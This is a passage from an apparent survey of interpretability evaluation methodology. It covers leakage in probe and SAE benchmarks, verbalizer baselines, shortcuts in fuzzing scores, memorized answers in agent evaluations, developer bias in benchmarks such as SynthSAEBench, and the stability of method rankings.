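| Duplicates | Having the same web page in both sets |
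| Illegitimate features | Letting a method work out the answer from the input text when the claim is about activations |
| Temporal leakage | Using later training checkpoints to predict when a model will acquire an ability |
| Dependence between training and test data | Putting prompts from one template in both sets |
| Sampling bias | Testing a latent's description only on texts where the latent fires strongly or not at all |

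Testing on the training data is the simplest form of leakage. Suppose a latent fires on legal text, but the ten examples that a language model uses to describe it all concern tenants. The description "disputes between tenants and landlords" fits all ten but would fail on a divorce case. Similarly, if every prompt uses one of twenty names, a circuit-finding method may keep connections that matter only for those names, and the circuit will look more faithful on these prompts than on new ones.

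Choosing a latent by its test score can greatly inflate that score because there are so many latents to choose from. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none related to the concept being tested, and each classifies texts no better than a coin flip. On 100 test texts, a typical latent gets about 50 right, but the best gets about 70. The best of 26 equally useless layers would get about 60, if the layers' errors were unrelated.

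Princeton University's *REFORMS* page, which accompanies a checklist for machine-learning studies, gives normalizing training and test data together as an example of leakage. With thousands of ordinary prompts, this probably makes little difference to an interpretability result, because the mean and variance contain no labels and a single prompt barely changes them.

Preprocessing that uses labels is much more dangerous. Suppose a researcher has activations for 400 statements, half true and half false. Before splitting the data, the researcher subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and keeps only each activation's component along that difference. If the activations are pure noise in $d$ independent dimensions, and $n$ is the number of statements, a classifier trained on half of these components will label about this share of the other half correctly:

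$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 2{,}304$, as in Gemma-2-2B, the share is about 99%, even though there is no real signal to find. Each test statement contributed to the direction, and in so many dimensions that small contribution is enough to identify its label. The effect would be weaker with real activations, which vary mainly along fewer directions. Including test statements when computing the direction is still the same mistake as using the outcome to fill in missing values.

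Dependence between training and test examples is harder to spot than duplication. In one histopathology study, images of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the study's claim was about new patients. Two prompts that differ only in whether John gives away an apple or a pear are related in a similar way. A probe trained on one and tested on the other may only be recognizing the template.

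The last group is unusually broad. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. Taken literally, their definition would count every synthetic testbed as leakage whenever someone uses it to support a claim about language models. It is more useful to treat unrealistic data as a separate problem and reserve "leakage" for information that improperly reaches a method or its evaluation.

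### Describing activations without seeing them

The clearest case of illegitimate information in interpretability involves *verbalizers*, language models that describe another model's activations in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these descriptions contain privileged information, meaning information available from the described model's internals but not from reading its input or prompting it.

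They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation vector into a prompt for an unmodified model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations for a whole text, much like the activation oracles used on model organisms. In a standard test, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency from the activations. The target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model.

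As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the model the original text and the question, with no activations. Average accuracy over six kinds of fact was:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question. The researchers inserted the vector at every layer in turn and counted the method as correct if the right answer appeared in any output.

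LIT never sees the text and answers from the activations, but it may get little more from them than the text itself. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15, then asked an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions about the reconstruction. That copy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. This test therefore can't show whether a verbalizer such as LIT reports the target's knowledge or recovers the text and answers from its own knowledge.

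To separate the two, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizers had never seen. When the people's attributes matched what one might guess from their names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled, its accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer scored higher when graded on the *original* answers than on the shuffled ones, which suggests it was guessing from the names. When the attributes were invented too, LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong.

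The zeros may have arisen because the verbalizer cannot name a country absent from its training data, even if it reads the activations correctly, or because the activations do not contain the country in a readable form. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers to each question, the researchers trained the verbalizer on the same invented world as the target. LIT averaged 0.24 and a simple probe trained directly on the activations averaged 0.25, so the activations may have contained little readable information about the answers.

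In the opposite arrangement, where the verbalizer knew about the invented people and the target did not, LIT averaged 0.27. LIT therefore did no better when the target knew the facts than when it didn't. The standard fact-recall test has a documented problem with illegitimate information, so a good score on it is not evidence that a method can access a model's private knowledge.

For model organisms, the matching control is an auditor who can only chat with the model. Minder and colleagues included this control in their study of narrow fine-tuning, and auditors who saw activation differences still did much better, so their result doesn't have this problem.

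### Test items that give away the answer

The way a program builds test items can also reveal the answer. In *fuzzing*, an automated interpretability method, a language model judges whether marked tokens in a text fit a latent's description. The program marks the tokens where the latent fires in positive examples, but negative examples have no such tokens, so it has to mark others.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied these examples on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents. In positives, the program marked only tokens where the latent reached at least 30% of its highest value in the text. But it set the number of marks on negatives by counting every token in the positives where the latent was active at all. Negatives for GPT-2 latents therefore had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for positives.

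Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks. Given the number of marks the negatives have, it reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over positives and negatives, against 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A version without this number reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, against 0.844 for the language models. Chen had fixed this version before the test, so the result isn't due to choosing the rule afterwards. A similar comparison on a small set of Gemma latents was inconclusive.

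A high fuzzing score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a description is good. But the language models may not have used the shortcut. Their judgments didn't follow the number of marks, and removing the cues didn't change the overall score of the Llama scorer that Chen retested. Chen also found no proof that published rankings are wrong.

The risk is greater when a scorer is trained on flawed examples. A related task is to predict how strongly a latent fires on each token. In Neuronpedia's examples, the token that activates the latent most strongly is at the center of the text 91% of the time. A small model trained on these examples without descriptions scored 83% as high as the same model trained with descriptions.

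### Answers that are already published

An AI agent may have already seen the test's answers in its training data. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the parts of circuits from six published analyses, and graded its explanations by how closely they matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But Claude showed signs of having memorized the results for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues.

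A simpler system that read a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. Agreement with a published answer is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent investigates. The published answers can also be wrong. One attention head was supposed to attend to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of the cases they checked.

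*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* warns that leakage could invalidate future tests on natural circuits. Semi-synthetic circuits are safer only while their answers stay out of the agents' training data. InterpBench has been public since 2024, so newly generated circuits would be a better test for future agents.

### What fresh samples fix

A generator makes some leakage easy to avoid, because researchers can draw a new test set after they finish choosing their settings. In SynthSAEBench, exact duplicates almost never occur because firing strengths are continuous.

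Small compiled programs can have so few possible inputs that new samples mostly repeat old ones. The x-counting program, with three possible tokens and four positions, has only 81. This overlap is harmless if the claim covers only those 81 inputs.

New samples also don't provide new ground truth, because every sample from one SynthSAEBench model is built from the same planted directions, much as many medical images can come from one patient. If a researcher tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the best MCC, testing it on new samples can't show whether it suits only this model. The particular directions probably matter little, since MCC averages over thousands of them, but all the samples also share the same trees and frequencies.

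Choosing settings by MCC, or setting an SAE's L0 to the true number of active features, is leakage because nobody could do either on a language model. This is true even if the choice works equally well on other synthetic models. Such leakage is possible in any testbed that publishes its answers, but whether it happens depends on how researchers use them. Developers who tune their own method this way gain an extra advantage over competitors.

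Drawing fresh data from a generator doesn't remove illegitimate clues either. When data is simulated in the standard way for causal discovery, sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order just as well on a new sample as on an old one.

### Checks for leakage

Researchers can prevent most problems of the first group by splitting their data more carefully. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2019), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, showed that performance figures can be seriously wrong when researchers use a single cross-validation both to tune a model and to estimate its error. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests on each part after training on the rest. A nested version keeps the two jobs apart. For a probe, it would work like this:

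1. Group all prompts that share a template, and divide the groups into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. Using only the other four, run a second cross-validation to choose the layer, and repeat the normalization for each split.
3. Refit the normalization and the probe for the chosen layer on all four parts, and score the probe once on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the five parts and average the scores.

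The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer.

For synthetic data, researchers should hold out entire generators as well as samples. They could tune an SAE's settings on several synthetic models, then use the same settings to train SAEs on new models with different directions, trees and frequencies. For circuits, they could tune a method on some of InterpBench's networks and test it on others. For model organisms, they could hold out whole behaviors, so that an auditing tool tuned on flattery is tested on a different behavior.

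Shuffling the labels can expose unsuspected leakage, but only if researchers shuffle before the first step that uses labels. In the example with 16,384 useless latents, shuffling first and then repeating the selection would again produce a score of about 70%, which reveals the leakage. Shuffling after choosing the latent would produce about 50% and make the original 70% look genuine.

One can detect dependence between prompts by giving all prompts from the same template one random label, much as a control task gives each word a random tag. A probe that predicts these labels on test prompts has learned to recognize templates. Shuffling each prompt's label separately would not reveal this, because two nearly identical prompts would often get different labels.

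Shuffling labels can't detect every illegitimate clue, because it also breaks the link between the clue and the answer. A text-only baseline is the right check for a verbalizer. For descriptions of latents, Chen proposes that the score with the real description must beat the score of every rule that doesn't use descriptions, and that the score with a shuffled description must not. On ordinary text without the cues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the latent's activity when given the real description and 0.013 when given another latent's.

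Kapoor and Narayanan also propose a model info sheet with 21 questions. Researchers have to argue that they kept training and test data apart, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population their claim is about. A broader checklist from Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, has 32 items, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Its authors designed it for scientific claims that rest on a model's performance, and they exclude research that only aims to improve methods. Interpretability testbeds often serve both purposes, so some items need adapting:

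| REFORMS item | Version for interpretability |
|---|---|
| Population the claim is about | Which models, layers and kinds of text does the claim cover? |
| Why the data represent it | In which measured respects do the synthetic data resemble real activations? |
| Model selection and tuning | Which data and known answers did the researchers use to choose layers, latents, L0 and thresholds? |
| Preprocessing without test data | Did any average, principal component or SAE depend on the test prompts? |
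| Dependencies and duplicates | Do the training and test sets share templates, names or planted directions? |
| Legitimate inputs | How much of the answer could the method get from the text, the format of the items or published work? |

Kapoor and Narayanan say info sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war studies, but they already knew what the errors were when they checked. They also warn that a sheet can give false assurance, since nobody can verify its answers without the code and data. Making those answers verifiable for a synthetic benchmark means publishing the generator and the script that chose the settings, along with the final scores.

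## When the developers of a method also build its benchmark

Even without leakage, the person who chooses the data, metric and competing methods for a comparison has often developed one of the methods. *The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) describes how journals and referees in computational biology require researchers who propose a method to compare it with existing ones, which makes them "judge, jury and executioner" of their own work. It examined 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and none presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two metrics. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

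The survey can't show how much of this is bias, because researchers may not publish methods that lose. Rankings of other people's methods are more informative. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a series of talks on matching short DNA sequences to a genome. Every speaker ranked their own program first and one called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, since the speakers had no reason to favor it.

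### How bias enters without dishonesty

Researchers usually test a method on the kind of data they know, which is also the kind they designed it for. They choose metrics that measure what they were trying to achieve, and they compare the method with others they already know how to run. Each choice can be reasonable and still favor the new method.

Developers also often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron's warning that researchers can cheat inadvertently by "not putting as much effort into optimizing the dull old standard". Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, give the example of developers who look for a bug when their new method does badly but accept the result when a competing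 method does badly.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the developers report the best of 20 random settings for their own method but try only one for the competitor, their method will lead by about 0.037 on average. If the better settings really are better, this lead will persist on fresh test data, and the developers can remove it only by tuning the competitor too.

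Selective reporting happens after the results are in. Researchers may try several variants of a method and describe only the best, or leave out a dataset for reasons that seem sound. They may also drop runs in which the method gives no answer, which improves its average if those runs were on the hardest datasets.

### New methods in other people's hands

Buchka and colleagues measured the combined effect for one group of methods, which clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. From 27 studies, they collected pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in later papers by researchers who had developed neither. They counted how often the newer method won, with ties as half a win:

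| Unit of comparison | Paper introducing the newer method | Later neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 18 of 19 (95%) | 49.5 of 77 (64%) |
| Separate analysis within a paper | 136.5 of 164 (83%) | 408.5 of 667 (61%) |

The newer methods won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so they were probably better on average, but by much less than their developers' papers suggested. Some of the gap would appear even if every developer tested fairly, because methods that were unlucky in their first comparison may never have been published, and the published ones would then tend to do worse later. Buchka and colleagues ignored the size of each difference, and the person extracting the results knew which papers were neutral. They could not calculate confidence intervals because many comparisons came from the same papers or involved the same methods.

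Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes of this optimism in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. For each of two tasks, they took two methods, reproduced the results from the paper introducing each one, and then tested each method with the other paper's data, competitors and metrics. One task was sorting cancer patients into subtypes, judged mostly by whether survival differed between the subtypes. The other was finding genes whose activity differs between two groups, using simulated data.

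| Method | Task | In its own design | In the other design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Clearly the best, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets | Among the three worst at finding survival differences |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | First or joint first on two of four criteria | Still the best, with 16 of 34 datasets |
| SFMEB | Gene activity | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings |
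| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good, with failures in some settings | Worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Changing the data had the largest effect, even for cancer subtypes, where both papers had used the same public archive. All ten cancer types in NEMO's design were also in PINSPlus's. PINSPlus had found significant survival differences in nine of the ten when its own developers prepared the data, so its poor results in NEMO's design were probably mainly due to differences in how the data was prepared.

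These reversals do not prove that the developers favored their own methods, and Nießl and colleagues did not assume that any of them had. One error worked against the developers, because the code for SFMEB sometimes reported one minus the correct score and made competitors look better than they were. The reversals may also partly reflect that Nießl and colleagues knew the methods less well than the developers did and kept the original settings even on new data. Four methods, chosen partly because their code was available and worked, are too few for a general estimate.

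NEMO was the only method that held up, and its developers had settled most of their study design before testing it. They had published a comparison of existing methods a year earlier and then added NEMO's results. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect if separating method development from benchmark building reduces bias.

### Who built the interpretability testbeds

The main interpretability testbeds all share authors with methods that researchers could test on them:

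| Testbed | Author in common | Method that person also helped develop |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | János Kramár | JumpReLU SAEs, and AtP*, a fast way to estimate the effects of interventions |
| InterpBench | Adrià Garriga-Alonso | ACDC |
| SAEBench | Adam Karvonen | Matryoshka SAEs |
| SynthSAEBench | David Chanin | BeFOND |

The overlap makes bias possible but isn't evidence of it. In a field this small, people who know enough to build a testbed have usually also worked on methods. It also matters whether the method or the benchmark came first. Kramár's methods came after Tracr, whose paper doesn't rank methods, and BeFOND came several months after SynthSAEBench. ACDC already existed when Garriga-Alonso and his colleagues built InterpBench and tested circuit-finding methods on it. Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench appeared in the same year.

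InterpBench trains its networks by replacement, and those networks have small gradients. Both features could give ACDC an advantage over methods that rely on gradients. Any such advantage would exist no matter who built the benchmark, but people with no stake in ACDC would have had more reason to look for another way to train the networks.

### BeFOND and its competitors

BeFOND shows how much settings can matter when a new method is tested on an existing benchmark. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) used 16,384 latents instead of the recommended 4,096 for its main comparison on SynthSAEBench, and left out the step that scales a child feature's strength by its parent's.

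According to the paper, the extra latents test whether SAEs with enough capacity can recover rare features. This is a sensible test for BeFOND, because its learning rule is meant to stop rare features from being learned more slowly than common ones. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had recommended narrower SAEs to match those for language models, so the wider setting is less like BeFOND's intended use. The dataset description mentions the change to child features without giving a reason. All methods received the same data, but the change may suit BeFOND's on-or-off latents.

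The paper also reports results with 4,096 latents, and an appendix gives results for competitors with better settings. The MCC scores were:

| SAE | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents, original settings | 16,384 latents, improved settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.812 |
| JumpReLU | 0.745 | 0.483 | 0.861 |
| Matryoshka | 0.756 | 0.583 | 0.841 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.708 | 0.813 | not tested |
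| BeFOND | 0.812 | 0.898 | not applicable |

The first two columns of scores are averages over three runs, and the last column comes from single runs. With the original settings, 8,069 of JumpReLU's 16,384 latents never fired. The improved settings cut that number to 367. They included ways to revive inactive latents, a learning rate that fell near the end of training, and a different number of active latents.

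BeFOND's lead over Matryoshka at full width fell from 0.31 with the original settings to about 0.06 with the improved ones, roughly the same as its lead with 4,096 latents. Its lead over the closest competitor fell from 0.085 to about 0.04. BeFOND still came first, so tuning doesn't explain its whole advantage. But the paper's main chart shows the original settings, so a reader who looked only at that chart would greatly overestimate BeFOND's lead over the most widely used SAEs. The effect of unequal tuning on SynthSAEBench scores is therefore *documented*, while the effect of the change to child features is only *possible*. Repeating the comparison with the standard setting would measure the second effect.

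The results with the improved settings also show that much of the reason for BatchTopK's low earlier full-width score, an MCC of about 0.53, was how the SAE was trained. That score is therefore weaker evidence that SAEs do badly even with a latent for every feature.

### The case for developer-built benchmarks

BeFOND's competitors did better because they were trained with improved settings from a collection that Chanin, who also co-wrote BeFOND, had released for SynthSAEBench. An outsider with no stake in the result but less knowledge of how to train the competitors might have used the default settings and published the misleading comparison in good faith.

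Developers are also often the only people willing to build a benchmark early on. Bartoš and colleagues want to separate method development from benchmark building, but they accept that a field needs some methods and simulation studies before it can start a shared benchmark. Before SynthSAEBench, researchers who wanted planted features mostly used small models that differed from paper to paper.

Some developers also publish results that count against their own tools. Chanin helped build SAEBench, and his 2026 audit showed that one of its metrics can rank a perfect SAE below trained ones. The BeFOND paper includes the figures that shrink BeFOND's lead. These examples show that a developer's benchmark can be honest and useful, but they don't show how often developers withhold unfavorable results.

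### Remedies

Researchers who run a neutral comparison have no stake in which method wins, but they may still use a method badly. One solution is to let each method's developers choose its settings while someone else runs the test. A neutral tester must also have no interest in a bad result. Korznikov and colleagues, who were questioning whether SAEs work, obtained very low scores on SynthSAEBench with settings carried over from a smaller experiment. They may have chosen those settings innocently, but critics have no more reason than rival developers to keep tuning a method until it does well.

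Freezing a benchmark's configuration stops researchers from adjusting it to suit a method, but developers still gradually fit their methods to the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released a standard version of SynthSAEBench but deliberately let users change any part of it, which is useful for finding out why a method fails. Researchers who change the settings could be required to report the standard result as well.

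Bartoš and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark to deal with this. Researchers with a new method run it on all the existing data generators, and can reuse stored results for competing methods instead of running unfamiliar ones themselves. Anyone who adds a new generator runs all the existing methods on it. The group has built a prototype for statistical methods that correct for publication bias. Developers could still design their methods to rank highly overall, and results from a poorly tuned method would stay in the benchmark until someone replaced them.

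Giving both methods the same tuning budget would address the problem in the BeFOND comparison most directly, but that budget could be measured in runs or in computing time. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK in the part of training that the researchers timed. An equal number of runs would therefore give BeFOND far more computing time, while equal computing time would allow about a dozen BatchTopK settings to be tried for each BeFOND setting. Reporting both the number of runs and the total time would let readers judge whether the comparison was fair.

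Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing any results, makes it hard to drop an unfavorable dataset or metric unnoticed. As Nießl and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop researchers from planning a favorable test. Using another group's design would prevent that, but the design might not test what is new about the method.

Hidden test sets go further, because developers can't tune to answers they don't have. In the DREAM challenges in biology, which Stolovitzky helped to develop, organizers fix the assessment and developers submit their results. *Toward better benchmarking* lists reduced overfitting and impartial comparison among the benefits of similar challenges in cancer research. It also lists drawbacks, including a narrower scope than open-ended research, weak incentives to take part, and fatigue from too many challenges.

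A hidden test would be easy to run for SAEs. Organizers could publish activation vectors from a secret version of SynthSAEBench and withhold the planted directions, the trees and the true L0. Teams would submit their learned directions, and the organizers would compute the MCC. This would also prevent teams from choosing settings by MCC. For circuits, organizers could release newly trained networks and withhold the circuits. The organizers' choice of generator could still favor one method, so the test would be fairer if developers of competing methods each contributed a generator.

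## Whether method rankings survive a change of simulator

A hidden test can fairly show which method did best on the organizers' data, but another generator might have produced a different winner. This matters because researchers usually use a testbed to choose between methods. For someone deciding whether to train a Matryoshka or a BatchTopK SAE on a language model, it helps little to know that one of them reaches an MCC of 0.76 on synthetic data, since the same design will score higher on an easier generator and lower on a harder one. It would be more useful to know that one design scores higher than the other on nearly every generator anyone has tried. Absolute scores matter mainly for deciding whether any method is good enough to rely on.

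A ranking that holds across generators can still fail on a language model if all the generators leave out the same thing. But if the ranking changes between generators, researchers can't use it until someone finds out which generator is closer to the real case. In the cross-design experiment on bioinformatics methods, for example, one method fell from clear first place to the bottom three when it was tested under another paper's design.

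### Measuring agreement between rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same $n$ methods agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The paper that introduced BeFOND provides a five-method example. It scored the same kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench at two widths, and by MCC they ranked as follows:

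| SAE | Rank with 4,096 latents | Rank with 16,384 latents | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Matryoshka | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 5 have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the first ranking and 41 have at least 0.3, so a random order would reach 0.3 about a third of the time.

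Much of the disagreement came from poor training settings. With improved settings for the wide BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and the old score for matching pursuit, the correlation rises to 0.8. It would be 0.9 if BatchTopK (0.812) and matching pursuit (0.813) swapped ranks, which could easily happen in a rerun. Rank correlation gives a near tie the same weight as a wide gap, so it means little without an estimate of the noise.

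### Telling a reversal from noise

Chanin measured one source of noise by running each SAEBench metric five times on the same published SAE with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any spread came from the evaluation. Suppose $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores. The difference between two single-run scores then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, a difference is reliable at the 95% level if it exceeds

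$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
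| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A lead of 0.02 is therefore convincing on causal editing but meaningless on sparse probing with one latent. On targeted probe perturbation, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The audit reports thresholds of 1.6$s$ for three runs per SAE and 1.0$s$ for five, but its formula gives about 2.3$s$ and 1.5$s$.

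These thresholds leave out the variation between SAEs trained with different seeds. To measure that, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested SAEs each training step used. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. That would happen with probability 3/8 if the four variants were equally good, so these nine metrics give no reason to prefer any of them.

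The metrics also ranked these similar SAEs differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.08. The average was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed more in design and sparsity. Rankings of similar SAEs are therefore the least likely to hold under any change, including a change of seed.

A reversal between two generators is real only if method A reliably beats method B on one and B reliably beats A on the other. If A leads by 0.10 on the first generator and by 0.01 on the second, changing the generator affected the size of the lead, but there is no evidence that it changed the order.

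### Varying SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed one property of their benchmark at a time and retrained the SAEs. Under the standard settings, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, and matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance.

| Property | Range | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of random correlations | None to 2.5 times the standard setting | Mostly the same leaders |
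| Complexity of the correlation pattern | Rank 1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Frequency of all features | Multiplied by a common factor | Same leaders |
| Depth of the trees | Up to seven levels, with two children per parent | Same leaders |
| Spread of each feature's strength | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 10 | Plain L1 SAEs have the best MCC when the spread is large |
| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | Matching pursuit reconstructs better with fewer dimensions, while other SAEs reconstruct worse |

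The result for L1 SAEs, the standard kind, is an exception because they did poorly on every measure with the deeper trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why wide variation in strength favors these SAEs.

The largest spread, a standard deviation of 10, is also extreme, because the average strength is only between 4 and 5. About a third of the draws are negative, and the generator sets those to zero. Under the paper's definition of F1, these features still count as present even though they add nothing to the activation vector, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of only about 0.67. This can explain part of the fall in F1 across all the SAEs, but not the change in MCC, which depends only on directions.

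These tests support the Matryoshka lead across a fairly wide range of settings. But they all keep the trees and start from one standard configuration, so they provide little evidence about what happens when several properties change together.

### How matching pursuit uses superposition

Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to fit the remainder left by the earlier ones. When there are many latents for the number of dimensions, one will usually fit the remainder by chance, whether or not its feature is present. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the remainder's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536.

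These SAEs' reconstruction can therefore improve with superposition while their MCC and F1 fall. Superposition would appear to help this design if SAEs were ranked by reconstruction, but to hurt it if they were ranked by feature recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this kind of overfitting may be why simple encoders are hard to beat in practice.

But matching pursuit doesn't always rank low on recovery. In the five-method example, it rose from last to second when the SAE had a latent for every feature. A wider SAE may give it more correct directions to choose from, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation, and the other designs were poorly tuned at that width.

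### TopK and Matryoshka on two generators

The ranking was very different on Korznikov and colleagues' generator, which had no hierarchy or correlations. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none.

In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, and most features were rare. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

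It is tempting to conclude that Matryoshka SAEs do well only when the data contain a hierarchy. But the two experiments differ in many other ways:

| | SynthSAEBench experiment | Experiment with independent features |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average number of active features | 34 | 20 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| SAE's L0 | 15 to 45 | 20 |
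| Relationships between features | Trees and weak correlations | None |
| Main measure of recovery | MCC and F1 | Similarity to the closest latent |
| TopK tested | No | Yes |

The second generator has many more active features relative to its dimension. If we estimate a feature's strength by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction, random overlaps with the other active features add an error of roughly $\sqrt{19/100} \approx 0.44$ times the typical strength. In SynthSAEBench the error is about $\sqrt{33/768} \approx 0.21$ times the typical strength.

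Training differed as well. The extra loss that revives inactive latents usually trains them to reconstruct what the SAE missed. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest nested SAE misses much more than the full one, so the usual loss gives the smallest SAE's inactive latents the wrong target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed a separate extra loss for each nested SAE. This left fewer inactive latents and improved the scores, especially at low L0.

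In the runs by Korznikov and colleagues on SynthSAEBench, TopK also ranked first and Matryoshka last, even though that benchmark arranges features in trees. This is the best evidence that hierarchy isn't the whole explanation. Training settings therefore seem to matter at least as much as the generator here.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. The limit doesn't match the data especially well, since the number of active features varies between inputs, typically by four or five. BatchTopK allows this variation but still failed, so its failure probably came from training rather than an unsuitable assumption about the data.

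On Gemma-2-2B, versions of TopK with randomly frozen parts performed nearly as well as the fully trained version, and the same was true of other SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the synthetic setup. They may be right, but the test compares each SAE with its own frozen versions, so it doesn't show whether TopK recovers more of a language model's features than BatchTopK does.

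### When the ranking of metrics changes

Researchers also use synthetic data to choose between metrics, and those choices can depend on the generator too. Chanin calculated how well SAEBench metrics agreed with MCC on the standard SynthSAEBench and on three variations of it. The rank correlations among trained SAEs were:

| Metric | Standard | Strengths 2.5 times as variable | Features half as common | Features 1.5 times as common |
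|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The audit treats the fall from 0.90 to −0.10 as a sign that spurious correlation removal is unreliable, and says the fall is too large to come from the random choice of test tasks. But each variation had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, compared with 35 SAEs and three sets for the standard version. If the true correlation were 0.65 everywhere, a sample of five SAEs would give −0.10 or less about one time in ten, and having three such samples makes at least one result that low more likely.

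Sparse probing shows an equally large swing, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 in that variation and doesn't count it as a failure. The same caution should apply to spurious correlation removal. Stronger reasons to distrust that metric, such as its low score for a perfect SAE, don't depend on these small samples.

### Circuit methods on InterpBench and trained models

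In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that two groups of methods were best at locating circuits in trained language models: attribution methods, which estimate the importance of each connection, often from gradients, and mask-optimization methods, which learn which connections to keep. Methods that rely on gradients could rank lower on InterpBench because its networks have small gradients.

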